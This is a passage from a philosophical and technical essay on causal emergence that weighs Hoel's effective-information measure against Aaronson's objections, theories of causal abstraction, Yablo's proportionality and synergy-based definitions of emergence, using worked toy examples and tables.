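It also follows that a coarse-graining into groups of equal size cannot raise effective information, because equal weights on the microstates add up to equal weights on the macrostates. When he revised the theory, Hoel came across a case in which eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. The effective information is 1 bit at both scales. He found this counterintuitive and counted it against the measure, since the two groups seem to be an ideal macroscale.

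Replacing state 8 of the original eight-state chain with seven states that lead at random to one another leaves the macroscale unchanged, with two macrostates that each lead to themselves. But the microscale's effective information rises from 0.544 bits to 1 bit, which eliminates the causal emergence. Will, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, made the same point with a cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk. One could attach them to any system and mix them just enough to give every macrostate the same number of microstates. This would not affect the system's output, but the macroscale's effective information could no longer exceed the microscale's. So the amount of causal emergence depends on how many microscopic variants each macrostate has, even if the variants make no difference to anything.

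Nobody in the debate disputes that the effective information of a whole system is no higher at a macroscale if one uses observed frequencies at both scales. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, credit Aaronson with pointing this out, although they find gains with other measures. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) contains the general result that total measures such as mutual information fall or stay the same at a macroscale.

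### Hoel's defence of equal weights

Hoel sent Aaronson a five-page response, which Aaronson posted on 5 June 2017, adding that he stood by what he had written. Hoel also replied in the comments and later made his case at greater length in an essay, *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021). In it, he accepts that identical weights would remove the effect but denies that they make the comparison fair.

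Hoel argues mainly from how scientists run experiments. In a randomised trial of a cancer treatment, researchers assign patients to the treatment or the control at the scale of treatments, without first counting the microscopic arrangements that would qualify as "treated". In the comments, Hoel gives the example of a researcher who compares "firing" with "not firing" to learn how a drug weakens the connection between two neurons. If Aaronson were right, Hoel says, the researcher would have to find out how many subatomic states make up each and weight the result accordingly.

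Suppose a light switch controls its bulb perfectly, but nine times as many arrangements of its atoms count as "up" as count as "down". Weighting each arrangement equally gives "up" a probability of 0.9, and the mutual information between switch and bulb is 0.47 bits. For an otherwise identical switch with equal numbers of arrangements for "up" and "down", it is 1 bit, even though both switches control their bulbs equally well.

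This is a good argument against deriving every macroscale's weights from a count of microstates. But Aaronson's objection doesn't require that, because we can instead derive the microscale's weights from the macroscale's. If we set the switch to "up" and "down" equally often, as Hoel wants, the macroscale gets its full score of 1 bit. The atoms carry at least 1 bit in those same trials, so the macroscale still doesn't beat the microscale.

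Hoel replies that an analyst who gives state 8 half of the trials and divides the other half among the other seven states is already using the macroscale's grouping, so the experiment no longer belongs to the microscale. He illustrates this with a system of four elements, A, B, C and D, and a macroscale that leaves out D. If we use the same interventions at both scales, we must leave D out of the microscale too, and then we are comparing a model of A, B and C with itself.

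The example is less damaging than it looks. We can match the trials by doing to D whatever happened to it in the macroscale's experiment and recording the result. Measuring a variable doesn't require us to randomise it. Hoel is right that nobody would think of the weights 1/14 and 1/2 without noticing that seven of the states behave alike, but the microscale's transition matrix shows this, since seven of its rows are the same. Someone with only the microscale description can therefore design the better experiment.

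Hoel also denies that the data-processing inequality applies. He argues that it limits what a receiver can extract from a message that has already arrived, whereas moving to a macroscale changes what is sent. This describes his procedure accurately, but it also grants Aaronson's main premise, that the extra bits come from a change of inputs. A communications engineer who finds better inputs uses the channel better, but would not say that the code carries more information than the channel can.

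Hoel is also right that a measure of causation should not depend on how often states occur. But neither matched comparison for the eight-state chain uses observed frequencies. The experimenter chooses the weights in both, and the only requirement is that the two scales get the same ones.

*When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* contains an earlier answer to the objection that the experimenter creates the effect. Hoel suggests that nature may intervene on a system, and that its inputs may happen to be spread evenly over the macrostates. Aaronson replied that unknown influences could produce many other distributions. Even if the inputs were spread evenly over the macrostates, they would arrive at both scales at once, and the microscale would again score at least as high as the macroscale.

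### Choosing freely at both scales

Late in the discussion, Aaronson restated the objection in Hoel's terms of channels and interventions. One could start from some natural distribution over microstates and add up the weights to get the macrostates, or let the experimenter choose the distribution that gives the most information. Under either rule, the microscale does at least as well as the macroscale. Aaronson wrote that Hoel uses "an unholy hybrid" of the two, in which the experimenter may concentrate on useful interventions at the macroscale but has to spread the trials evenly over all the microstates at the microscale.

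Will had suggested the second comparison a little earlier, using channel capacity as the score at each scale. For the eight-state chain, channel capacity is 1 bit at both scales. For the chain with six random states and two stable ones, it is 1.25 bits at both, because merging the six random states loses nothing.

Greg Ver Steeg, another commenter, proposed a way to keep Hoel's ranking without the mismatch. One finds the capacity at each scale and divides it by log₂ of the number of states. The eight-state chain then scores 1/3 at the microscale and 1 at the macroscale. Here the macroscale wins because it does the same work with fewer states, which few reductionists would mind. It is a measure of economy, and it no longer supports the claim that the macroscale carries more causal information. (Hoel's revised theory makes a similar move by dropping the size term, and he says it escapes the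 objection.)

### Equal weights on which states?

Weighting by atoms makes a switch's score depend on something irrelevant, but weighting states equally can do so too. In Will's example, a wire turns a device off at any voltage in one range and on at any voltage in another. The score depends on how an analyst divides these ranges into states, even though the wire and the device stay the same. One "off" state and one "on" state give 1 bit. Splitting the "off" range in two lowers the score to 0.918 bits, because the device is then off in two-thirds of the trials. Splitting the "on" range in two as well brings it back to 1 bit. With nine "off" states and one "on" state, the score is 0.47 bits, the same as for the switch weighted by its atoms.

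Hoel would say that the theory rules out unbalanced groupings because it selects the grouping with the highest score. But any grouping with equal numbers of "off" and "on" states scores 1 bit, however strangely it divides the two ranges, and few of these groupings describe the wire sensibly.

Will then adds the voltages in between, where the chance that the device turns on rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Merging this uncertain middle into one or a few states and dividing the two reliable ranges as finely as possible gives the highest effective information, because nearly all the trials then take place where the device behaves predictably. An engineer with a faulty device would do the opposite, since the reliable ranges need only one state each and the middle is the part worth studying closely. I think this is a more serious problem than the mismatch, because it affects which level the theory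 selects and not just how many bits it assigns.

Jacques Distler raised a related difficulty in the same discussion. If a system has infinitely many possible states, there may be no single distribution that counts as uniform. For example, a uniform distribution over the voltages in a wire is not uniform over power, since power rises with the square of the voltage, and there is no physical reason to prefer one measure to the other. The problem affects the microscale's score too, so setting the system to each microstate equally often is not a neutral starting point either. Aaronson's argument still holds, because the data-processing inequality applies to any distribution that both scales share.

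### Mechanisms and activity

*Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee 2022) criticises Hoel's account on several grounds and was published with its referees' reports. One referee takes a position between Hoel's and Aaronson's. The referee agrees that a macroscale can have more mutual information only because the interventions at the two scales are "incompatible", meaning that the macroscale's weights are not a coarse-graining of the microscale's, but sees nothing wrong with this as long as the question is about a mechanism's intrinsic nature and not a system's actual activity.

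Suppose that one neuron reliably makes another fire, and that the first neuron fires in 1% of time steps. Setting the first neuron to "firing" and "silent" equally often measures what the connection can do, and gives 1 bit. Using the actual frequencies measures how much information the first neuron passes to the second during normal brain activity, and gives only 0.08 bits. Both numbers are correct. When measuring normal activity, the detailed and coarse descriptions come from the same recording, so their weights automatically match and the coarse description can't score higher. The referee recommends other measures of emergence for studying normal activity.

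The distinction explains why an equal split can be the right choice for a mechanism even if the system never behaves that way, but it does less to justify the comparison between scales. The eight-state chain is one mechanism with one transition matrix, and a measure of what it can do gives 1 bit at either scale if the experimenter is free to choose the trials. The microscale figure of 0.544 bits measures what the mechanism does in a particular experiment, where seven-eighths of the trials set the system to states with identical effects.

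### What a higher score means

If a clinical trial had eight arms, one giving patients a drug and seven giving them the same placebo under different names, a statistician would merge the seven and assign half of the patients to the drug. The new trial would provide more information about the drug, partly because the seven placebos really are the same. Merging them would have been a mistake if they had been seven effective drugs. But nobody would conclude that "placebo" has a causal power that the seven pills lack.

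Effective information rises for the same kind of reason. The system determines whether changing the weights can help, but the gain comes from the change. Hoel makes a good case that one can measure the strength of a switch or a drug at its own scale without counting atoms. Aaronson has shown that the detailed description is never less informative about any given set of trials. These claims are compatible. It remains disputed whether scores from two different experiments can together show that causation is stronger at one level.

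The first theory gives little reason to think that a measure of causation can single out a privileged scale. A privileged macroscale should keep its advantage under reasonable changes of method, and using the same interventions at both scales is a very reasonable change. Hoel has since moved partly towards this view. In the primer he admits that nobody has proved effective information to be the uniquely correct measure of causation, and in 2025 he wrote that a theory of causal emergence should not rely on the assumptions behind effective information.

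Aaronson also asked what use it would be to learn that effective information was higher at one scale than at another. One answer is that it could help people plan experiments. In a 2017 preprint, Hoel proposes measuring effective information in ever larger groups of neurons, then concentrating interventions on the scale where it peaks. A neuroscientist could find that advice useful without believing that groups of neurons have causal powers beyond those of the neurons in them.

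## Are coarse variables genuine causes or convenient summaries?

Counting bits may be irrelevant if large-scale things have no effects of their own. In what is called the causal exclusion argument, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this may follow from what most scientists already believe. Suppose a woman feels thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. Her thirst supervenes on the state of her brain, so it could not have been absent without some difference in her neurons. The activity of those neurons is enough to move her arm. If the thirst is distinct from that activity, then either the movement has two separate sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same instant, or the thirst does nothing. Kim thought it absurd that every action should have two sufficient causes, so he concluded that thirst is either identical to something physical or epiphenomenal,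 meaning that it has no effects.

Kim's argument isn't specific to minds. According to *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, reductionists hold that the micro level of physical systems in general is causally complete, which leaves no room for additional causation at a macro level. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* presents Hoel's work as a quantitative challenge to Kim. If the eight-state chain has more effective information at the macroscale, then the macroscale seems to contribute something that the parts don't, which it couldn't do if it only compressed what the microscale contains.

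Even if we accept that comparison, it doesn't quite answer Kim's argument. Kim asks what produces an effect on a particular occasion, whereas effective information is an average over many experiments. Suppose the chain is in state 3. This guarantees that it will still be in the group of seven noisy states a moment later. Someone who knows that the chain is in state 3 learns nothing more about its future from hearing that it is in the group, so the macrostate makes no additional causal contribution on this occasion.

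Hoel has a second reply, which doesn't depend on averages. It rests on his distinction between prediction and causation, which he returns to in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). In Hoel's example, a signal arriving at a neuron may be enough to make it fire, but because of noise the signal isn't enough to bring about any exact exchange of ions. So the signal causes the firing, and "firing" is a coarse state. This reply is better, but it doesn't use effective information.

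### Setting a coarse variable to a value

Before asking whether a coarse variable has effects, we need to know what it means to intervene on one. Eberhardt and Lee argue that Hoel's account allows ambiguous interventions, in which an experimenter can set a coarse variable to the same value in several ways that have different effects. The standard example, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is total cholesterol. Its two major components are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a hypothetical study in which patients who keep their total cholesterol at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease. We can't conclude that a medium total is good for the heart, because a patient can reach it with high LDL and low HDL or with medium levels of both.

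Some invented risks show how much this can matter:

| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 20% |
| High | Low | Medium | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | High | High | 20% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total to "medium", the risk is either 40% or 10%, depending on the microstate. Hoel's rule weights the microstates within each macrostate equally, which gives 25%. That figure would be right if the doctor chose between the two microstates by tossing a coin, but no patient in the table has a risk of 25%.

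Averaging is often harmless in causal modelling. For example, a drug's average effect is worth knowing even if the drug works better in some patients than in others. Total cholesterol is different, as one of the referees for Eberhardt and Lee explains. Causal models assume that a cause influences its effect in the same way however it is brought about, but finding out how a doctor raised a patient's total cholesterol changes what we should expect to happen to the patient.

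Another referee doubted that the example counts against Hoel, since merging variables with opposite effects ought to reduce causal power. With the invented risks, the effective information to heart disease falls from 0.048 bits for separate LDL and HDL levels to 0.002 bits for total cholesterol. Anyone choosing variables by this measure would therefore keep LDL and HDL apart.

Hoel's version of the eight-state chain with unequal rows is a less clear case than it looks, because whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on which effect we are asking about. If the chain starts in state 2, the probability that it is in state 2 at the next step is 3/7, but if it starts in state 4, that probability is zero. Setting the chain to the group of seven therefore has an ambiguous effect on the exact next state. Its effect on the next macrostate is definite, because the chain is certain to stay in the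 group whichever member it starts from.

The real worry is that the grouping with the highest effective information might merge states with different effects at the macroscale too. This can happen even in a system with three states. Take an indicator lamp that is usually red, with occasional flashes of orange, and that sometimes gets stuck on green after an orange flash:

| Present state | Next: red | Next: orange | Next: green |
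|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Orange | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The microscale has 0.824 bits of effective information. Grouping red with orange gives 0.855 bits, the most of any grouping, so under the first theory "not green" versus "green" is the best causal model of this lamp. But red never turns directly to green, while orange does so one time in ten. If an engineer sets the lamp to "not green", the chance that it turns green at the next step depends on whether it is red or orange. Hoel's rule again averages the two chances, giving 5%.

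### Grouping first or running first

The same lamp illustrates Eberhardt and Lee's other objection. There are two ways to calculate the chance that a lamp set to "not green" has stuck on green after several steps. We can start half of the trials in red and half in orange, run the detailed lamp, and group the colours at the end. Or we can group at the start and run the two-state macroscale, in which "not green" turns to green with probability 0.05 at every step. The two calculations ought to agree, but they don't:

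| Number of steps | Run, then group | Group, then run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

After one step, about 95% of the lamps that haven't stuck are red, and red lamps have no immediate risk of sticking. The true risk soon settles at about 0.9% per step. But the macroscale uses the average risk for an even mixture of red and orange at every step, as if the lamps were reset each time. According to a referee, Eberhardt and Lee trace the problem to this kind of reference distribution, which the theory imposes on the system from outside.

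The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) expresses the objection as an equation. Let T be the transition matrix for one step, so that T × T is the matrix for two steps, and let A be the operation that coarse-grains a matrix. Then A(T) × A(T) should equal A(T × T), but for some groupings it doesn't, which means that coarse-graining and running the system forward do not commute.

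One referee asked why anyone should want dynamical consistency. It matters because a macroscale is supposed to work as a causal model in its own right. The lamp's macroscale doesn't, because anyone using it has to go back to the individual colours after every step to find out the current risk. Hoel and Brennan Klein added a test for dynamical consistency when they applied the first theory to networks. Hoel's 2025 theory also required consistency, although a later version drops the requirement. With the test, the lamp has no causal emergence.

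However, dynamical consistency doesn't guarantee that interventions are unambiguous. Suppose another lamp goes from red to red or orange with probability 0.5 each, and from orange to red or orange with probability 0.4 each and to green with probability 0.2. Green again stays green. If we start with an even mixture of red and orange, the lamps that haven't turned green remain evenly mixed, so grouping red and orange as "not green" before or after running the lamps gives the same answer at every step. The grouped description also has more effective information than the three separate colours, 0.758 bits against 0.730. But the chance of turning green at the next step is zero for red and 20% for orange. The macroscale predicts correctly only as long as nobody interferes with the mixture, which is a serious defect in a model of interventions.

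Consistency alone cannot pick out a level either. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) point out that collapsing every state into one satisfies it. The resulting description is never wrong about what comes next, but it is useless. They therefore define emergence as an improvement in some chosen attribute under an allowed, nontrivial coarse-graining. The attribute might be effective information, symmetry or the efficiency of a network. They conclude that emergence is relative to an observer's choices, and that optimising the attribute reduces this dependence without removing it.

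### Merging only states with the same effects

Eberhardt had already worked out a stricter way to build coarse variables, with Krzysztof Chalupka and Pietro Perona. They call it causal feature learning. The rule, as given by Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, is to merge two states only if setting the system to either of them gives every outcome the same probability:

P(t | do(i₁)) = P(t | do(i₂)) for every value t of the effect.

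His toy example is an animal or person who sees images and responds in one of two ways. The images may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Only the horizontal bar influences the response, but a hidden common cause makes the vertical bar help predict it too. When the experimenter only observes the images, the probability of one response takes four values: 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. When the experimenter chooses the image, it takes only two, 0.83 and 0.17. So predicting the response requires distinguishing four groups of images, but describing their effect on it requires only two, and the coarse cause is whether the image has a horizontal bar.

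Finding such groups would be impractical if it took a separate experiment for every image. Eberhardt and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the causal groups are almost always unions of the predictive groups. Researchers can therefore learn the predictive groups from ordinary data and use a few experiments to decide which to merge. Eberhardt and his colleagues also applied causal feature learning to wind and sea-surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific, and it recovered El Niño without being programmed to look for it.

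Eberhardt says the method identifies "a privileged level of aggregation". Merging states with the same effects loses no causal information, and merging any others makes interventions ambiguous. That is a much clearer reason to privilege a level than a higher score is, and it doesn't depend on how often the experimenter sets each state. For the original eight-state chain and the six AND gates, the method also gives the groupings that Hoel recommends, because the states he merges have identical effects.

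But the privilege depends on which effect someone has chosen. In Hoel's chain with unequal rows, the seven noisy states all belong together if the effect is "still in the group", and none of them do if it is the exact next state. The rule might also never merge any patterns of brain activity if applied literally, because no two are likely to have exactly the same effects on anything. Liu and Zhang allow for approximate as well as strict consistency, but then someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

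Computer scientists have formalised these questions in a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a high-level causal model faithfully represents a low-level one. The basic requirement is that intervening on the detailed model and then grouping its states should give the same result as grouping them first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. In *Abstracting causal models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) ask whether a model with beliefs, desires and intentions could be a faithful abstraction of a model of neurons. On this approach, an intention, unlike total cholesterol, would need to have the same effect whichever neurons realised it. Otherwise, there would be no single answer to what the intention does.

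The usual theory rules out ambiguous groupings, but scientists use them all the time. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that when researchers compress data, the condition that all versions of a coarse value have the same effects is often clearly false or impossible to check. They extend the formalism with projected abstractions, so that even total cholesterol can have a well-defined place in a causal model. But to give a single answer about the effect of a medium total, any such model needs an assumption about how often that total comes from each combination of LDL and HDL. Such an answer may be what a health ministry wants, if it knows how its policy will change people's diets. The answer depends on the policy as well as on cholesterol, and would change if people reached the same total in another way.

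### Better explanations or new powers?

A coarse variable that passes all of these tests might still be only a good way of describing what the parts do. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst defends this reading of Hoel in a 2020 preprint and in *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?* (Dewhurst, 2021). He distinguishes ontological emergence, in which genuinely new properties or powers appear at a higher level, from epistemic emergence, in which a higher-level description gives us better explanations or predictions. He thinks Hoel has shown only epistemic emergence.

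Dewhurst argues that a higher effective information score gives us a better causal explanation but needn't reveal a new causal power. Effective information measures how reliably interventions produce effects, and the theory of causation behind it, Woodward's interventionism, is mainly about how scientists use causal claims. Hoel could insist that interventions do measure powers, but nobody can intervene on a macrostate without also intervening on the microstate beneath it. To put the eight-state chain in the group of seven, an experimenter must put it in one of those seven states. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed" because they change two things at once. Dewhurst says that if the macrostate had gained some power from the intervention, there should be a matching change at the microscale, which has undergone the same intervention.

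Aaronson's matched trials make much the same point in bits: the detailed description is at least as informative about whatever the experimenter actually did.

Woodward answers the charge of fat-handedness by arguing that, although an intervention on one cause should normally leave other causes alone, this requirement makes no sense when one variable supervenes on the other. Nobody can change a room's temperature while keeping every particle's motion fixed, but that doesn't show that temperature has no effects. Woodward's answer seems right, and Dewhurst doesn't deny that there is macroscale causation in some sense. But the answer defends coarse causes by giving up the idea that they compete with their realisers, so it doesn't support the claim that the macroscale has extra causal power.

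Wilson (2024) defends that stronger idea in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describing metaphysical emergence as dependence on a material base combined with autonomy from it, where autonomy includes having distinctive effects. A rise in effective information doesn't establish this kind of emergence. The macroscale's two-row table follows from the eight-row table by arithmetic, and the group of seven never does anything that its members don't. Hoel says in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* that his account leaves room for theories on which truly novel laws appear at higher scales, which suggests that his account isn't one of them.

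Dewhurst suggests that Hoel has found a way to detect what Dennett calls real patterns, and doesn't conclude that causal emergence is an illusion. One example in Dennett's 1991 essay is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A small shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and someone tracking it can predict where it will be without working out every cell. James Ladyman and Don Ross turned the idea into a definition. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions from some physically possible point of view and encodes something about the world more efficiently than a complete list of details does. The pattern must also capture some aspect that one can't track without it.

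The noisy part of the eight-state chain fits this description well. An exact record of 1,000 steps among the seven states takes about 2,800 bits, because each step is a fresh random draw. Recording only that the chain never left the group takes almost no bits, and it lets us predict that the chain will stay there.

A real pattern is more than a convenience, because whether one encoding is shorter than another is a matter of fact. However, the best pattern depends on what we want to track and how many errors we can tolerate. Dewhurst cites the philosopher Holly Andersen, who holds that people with different interests can find different real patterns in the same world. Real patterns therefore support the view that many levels are real, but they don't single out one as the true level.

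"Epistemic" may be slightly too weak a word for Hoel's cleanest examples. The seven noisy states have identical effects whether or not anyone finds it useful to group them. A being that could track every detail wouldn't need the grouping, but it would be missing something if it never noticed that the seven rows of the table were the same. Dewhurst comes close to accepting this when he allows that, if causation is only the patterns that interventions reveal, causal emergence might count as ontological in a deflated sense. It still wouldn't provide the new causal power that traditional emergentists were looking for.

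### Causes in proportion to their effects

Coarse causes can be defended without appealing to new causal powers or to information measured in bits. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. The scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo calls the triangle's redness proportional to the effect, because it includes everything that mattered to her pecking, which "coloured" does not, and leaves out the exact shade, which "scarlet" includes.

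List and Peter Menzies used a related idea against Kim in 2009. They count something as a cause only if it makes a difference to the effect, and List's test for an agent's intentions uses the same idea. An intention can pass that test when the exact pattern of neurons fails it, and then the coarse cause excludes the detailed one, the reverse of what Kim feared. If the action depended on that exact pattern, the pattern counts as a cause too. So whether the intention or the neural pattern makes the difference is an empirical question, and the answer can vary from case to case.

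A reductionist can object that scarlet did make Sophie peck on that occasion, even if "red" better explains why she pecked. This is a fair objection to using proportionality as a test of whether something is a cause. Woodward treats proportionality more modestly, as a reason to prefer some causal claims over others. A claim that includes irrelevant detail may be true but misleading, because it suggests that the detail mattered.

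Effective information is not a measure of proportionality, though the two agree in some simple cases because irrelevant detail can lower effective information. Suppose we show Sophie eight shades equally often, two of which are red. The effective information from the exact shade to her response is 0.811 bits, and grouping the shades into red and not red raises it to 1 bit. But if four of the eight shades are red, it is already 1 bit for the exact shade, and grouping adds nothing, even though "red" is just as much the proportional cause as before.

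Proportionality and effective information sometimes pick out different causes. In the lamp that gets stuck after an orange flash, the grouping with the highest effective information merges red and orange, although the difference between them explains why the lamp got stuck. The highest effective information can also belong to a finer description than the proportional cause. Suppose a dial has five positions. Two always turn a bulb off, two always turn it on, and the middle one turns it on half of the time. The proportional cause has three values, "off", "middle" and "on", because the two "off" positions have the same effect, as do the two "on" positions. Its effective information is 0.667 bits. The five separate positions have 0.8 bits, more than any grouping, because four-fifths of the trials use reliable positions, compared with two-thirds for the three values.

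| System and effect | Proportional cause | Highest effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon, two of eight shades red: peck or not | Red or not | Red or not |
| Pigeon, four of eight shades red: peck or not | Red or not | Tie between "red or not" and the exact shade |
| Lamp with orange flashes: stuck on green or not | All three colours | Red and orange merged |
| Five-position dial: bulb on or off | Three kinds of position | All five positions |

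Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, report a similar result for continuous controls and regard it as a strength. They compare a dimmer with an on-off switch. When there is little noise in setting the control and in its effects, the dimmer has more effective information than the switch's 1 bit. As the noise grows, the dimmer falls below the switch, because the dimmer's intermediate positions become almost useless and lower its average. This is sensible advice for someone designing a device. But if the dimmer was halfway up when the light behaved oddly, an explanation has to mention the halfway position, however little control it offers.

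Effective information therefore measures something closer to how useful a set of controls is than to proportionality, or how well a cause fits its effect. Effective information and proportionality agree in Hoel's best-known examples largely because the states he merges have the same effects. Where they disagree, proportionality seems the better guide to what caused something, though it doesn't give a single score and won't rank all the descriptions of a system.

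Proportionality also picks out different levels for different effects. "Red" is the right cause for Sophie's pecking, but if a camera records the triangle's exact shade, "scarlet" is the right cause for the picture. A chess computer's plan to trap the queen may be the proportional cause of its next move, while a voltage explains why one of its transistors switched at a given instant. Neither explanation makes the other redundant, because they explain different effects.

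## Do other measures of emergence agree?

Effective information and proportionality can pick out different causes, so some of Hoel's results may be specific to his measure. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tried to rule this out in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, and published a revised version in 2025 as *Consilience in Causation*. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and for every one they found cases where a macroscale scored higher than the microscale. Other researchers define emergence without measuring causal strength, and their definitions agree with Hoel's much less often.

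### Sufficiency and necessity

The sufficiency of a cause *c* for an effect *e* is P(*e* | *c*), the probability of *e* when someone brings about *c*. Its necessity is 1 − P(*e* | not *c*), the probability that *e* fails to happen when something other than *c* does. Suppose that a bell rings 90% of the time when someone presses a button and 20% of the time when nobody does. Pressing the button then has a sufficiency S of 0.9 and a necessity N of 0.8. Comolatti and Hoel show that many well-known measures combine these two numbers:

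| Measure | Formula | Button and bell |
|---|---|---|
| Eells | S + N − 1 | 0.70 |
| Cheng | (S + N − 1) / N | 0.88 |
| Lewis | (S + N − 1) / S | 0.78 |
| Good | log₂(N / (1 − S)) | 3 |

The measure named after the philosopher Ellery Eells is the difference that pressing the button makes to the probability of a ring. Effective information also combines sufficiency and necessity, but in a different form, where determinism corresponds to sufficiency and degeneracy to low necessity.

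To calculate necessity, an analyst must decide what might have happened instead of *c*. Comolatti and Hoel try three intervention distributions. The first weights states by how often the system visits them in the long run, but a system that always settles into one state then appears to have no causes at all. The second weights all states equally, which can give absurd results if the model includes remote possibilities. For example, if a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England counts as equally to blame, because the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Comolatti and Hoel prefer the third, which includes only nearby alternatives. For a system in state 001, these might be the states that differ from it in one digit.

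### A macroscale with a perfect score

Comolatti and Hoel's main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, called ON and OFF. Every state in one group leads to states in the other, so the macroscale always alternates between ON and OFF, and its sufficiency and necessity are both 1. Comolatti and Hoel vary only the microscale, by making each state's successor less certain (noise) or making several states lead to the same successor (convergence). The macroscale outscored the microscale by the most when noise and convergence were both high, and tended to score lower when there was little of either. This was true of most measures under all three intervention distributions. A network of noisy NAND gates, in which the macroscale changes along with the microscale, gave broadly similar results.

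One exception was effective information calculated with observed frequencies, which is ordinary mutual information and never rose on average at the macroscale. Another measure, which counts how much the next state changes when one digit flips, was higher at the macroscale everywhere. Since this measure has no explicit basis in sufficiency and necessity, Comolatti and Hoel conclude that it is arguably not a proper measure of causation.

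These results are less surprising than they sound, because the macroscale has perfect sufficiency and necessity by construction. Any measure that rises with both will be higher at the macroscale once the microscale is noisy enough. The measures also aren't independent. Under certain assumptions, three of Pearl's measures reduce to those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng. Comolatti and Hoel treat such rediscoveries as a sign that researchers have converged on what causation is. They may be right, but the dozen measures are built from the same two terms, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for causal emergence than agreement among independent measures would be. Comolatti and Hoel also left out most measures of information flow, which they don't consider causal, and those were the most likely to disagree.

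Even measures this closely related can disagree about which scale wins. Here are the averages for two extreme versions of the 16-state system, with all states weighted equally:

| Microscale | Eells: micro, macro | Effective information: micro, macro |
|---|---|---|
| Each state has its own successor | 1, 1 | 4 bits, 1 bit |
| Each state leads at random to the other group | 0.07, 1 | 1 bit, 1 bit |

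In the noisy version, the macroscale scores much higher than the microscale on Eells's measure but only ties with it on effective information. In the orderly version, the two scales tie on Eells's measure, and the macroscale scores lower on effective information.

The two groups are the same size, so the weights match at both scales. The gain on Eells's measure therefore doesn't come from a change of weights, and Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to it, which strengthens Hoel's case.

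We can see where the gain comes from by coarse-graining the effect and the cause separately. One exact state scores 0.07 for bringing about another exact state, and 0.53 for bringing about "some OFF state", which is much easier to achieve. Replacing the exact cause with "some ON state" then raises the score to 1. As in the earlier point about proportionality, the exact cause wasn't necessary, because any other ON state would have worked too.

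The first step is harder to regard as a discovery about causation. Suppose a switch always turns on a bulb, which then glows in one of ten shades at random. On Eells's measure, the switch scores 1 for "on" but only 0.1 for any particular shade. Effective information is 1 bit whether or not we record the shade. A coarser description of the effect can therefore raise Eells's score simply because it leaves out the shade, which the switch never controlled.

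Comolatti and Hoel say they have shown only that a macroscale can score higher than a microscale on measures of causation, and that finding a system's natural scale is a separate problem.

### More than the parts predict separately

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, compare the whole with its parts instead of comparing two scales. Their theory uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from any one of the sources, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from several together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, use our two eyes as an example. Information about colour is redundant, because we keep it when we close either eye, but stereoscopic information about depth is synergistic.

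On this theory, a feature of a system is emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts by itself. The feature must still supervene on the parts, so someone who knew the state of every part would learn nothing more from it. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues uses two lights. At every step, each light is on or off at random, except that the two match if they matched at the previous step and differ if they differed. (In the original, this rule can fail.) Seeing one light doesn't help us predict what either light will do next. Seeing both lets us predict whether they will match, which is 1 bit of information, all of it synergistic. Whether the lights match is therefore an emergent feature. Rosas and colleagues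 call this causal decoupling, because the feature predicts its own future while neither light alone predicts anything.

This system has no causal emergence under Hoel's first theory. The pair of lights has four states, each with two equally likely successors, so the microscale has 2 − 1 = 1 bit of effective information. Grouping the states into "match" and "differ" gives two macrostates that always lead to themselves, so the macroscale also has 1 bit.

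In a second system, the first light comes on exactly when the two lights differed a moment ago, and the second light is set by a coin flip. Neither light alone predicts anything, but together they determine the first light's next state. Rosas and colleagues call this downward causation, since a feature of the whole affects one of the parts. The synergy is again 1 bit. Under the first theory, the microscale now scores higher than any coarser grouping, with 1 bit against at most 0.67.

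A system can also have causal emergence under the first theory but no synergy. The indicator lamp described at the start is an example, because synergy requires at least two parts and the lamp has only one.

Synergy also depends on what we count as a part. Suppose we describe the pair of lights by whether they match and whether the first one is on. These two facts still determine the state of both lights. But matching is now one of the parts, and its present value is enough to predict its future value, so the synergy is zero. Effective information doesn't change, because we have only renamed the four states. Mediano and colleagues discuss this kind of case and consider it a strength, since a theory about wholes and parts ought to give different results for different parts. That is reasonable for birds in a flock, where the parts are obvious. But it makes the theory a poor guide to a privileged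 level in any system that we could divide up in several equally good ways.

### Levels that need no help from below

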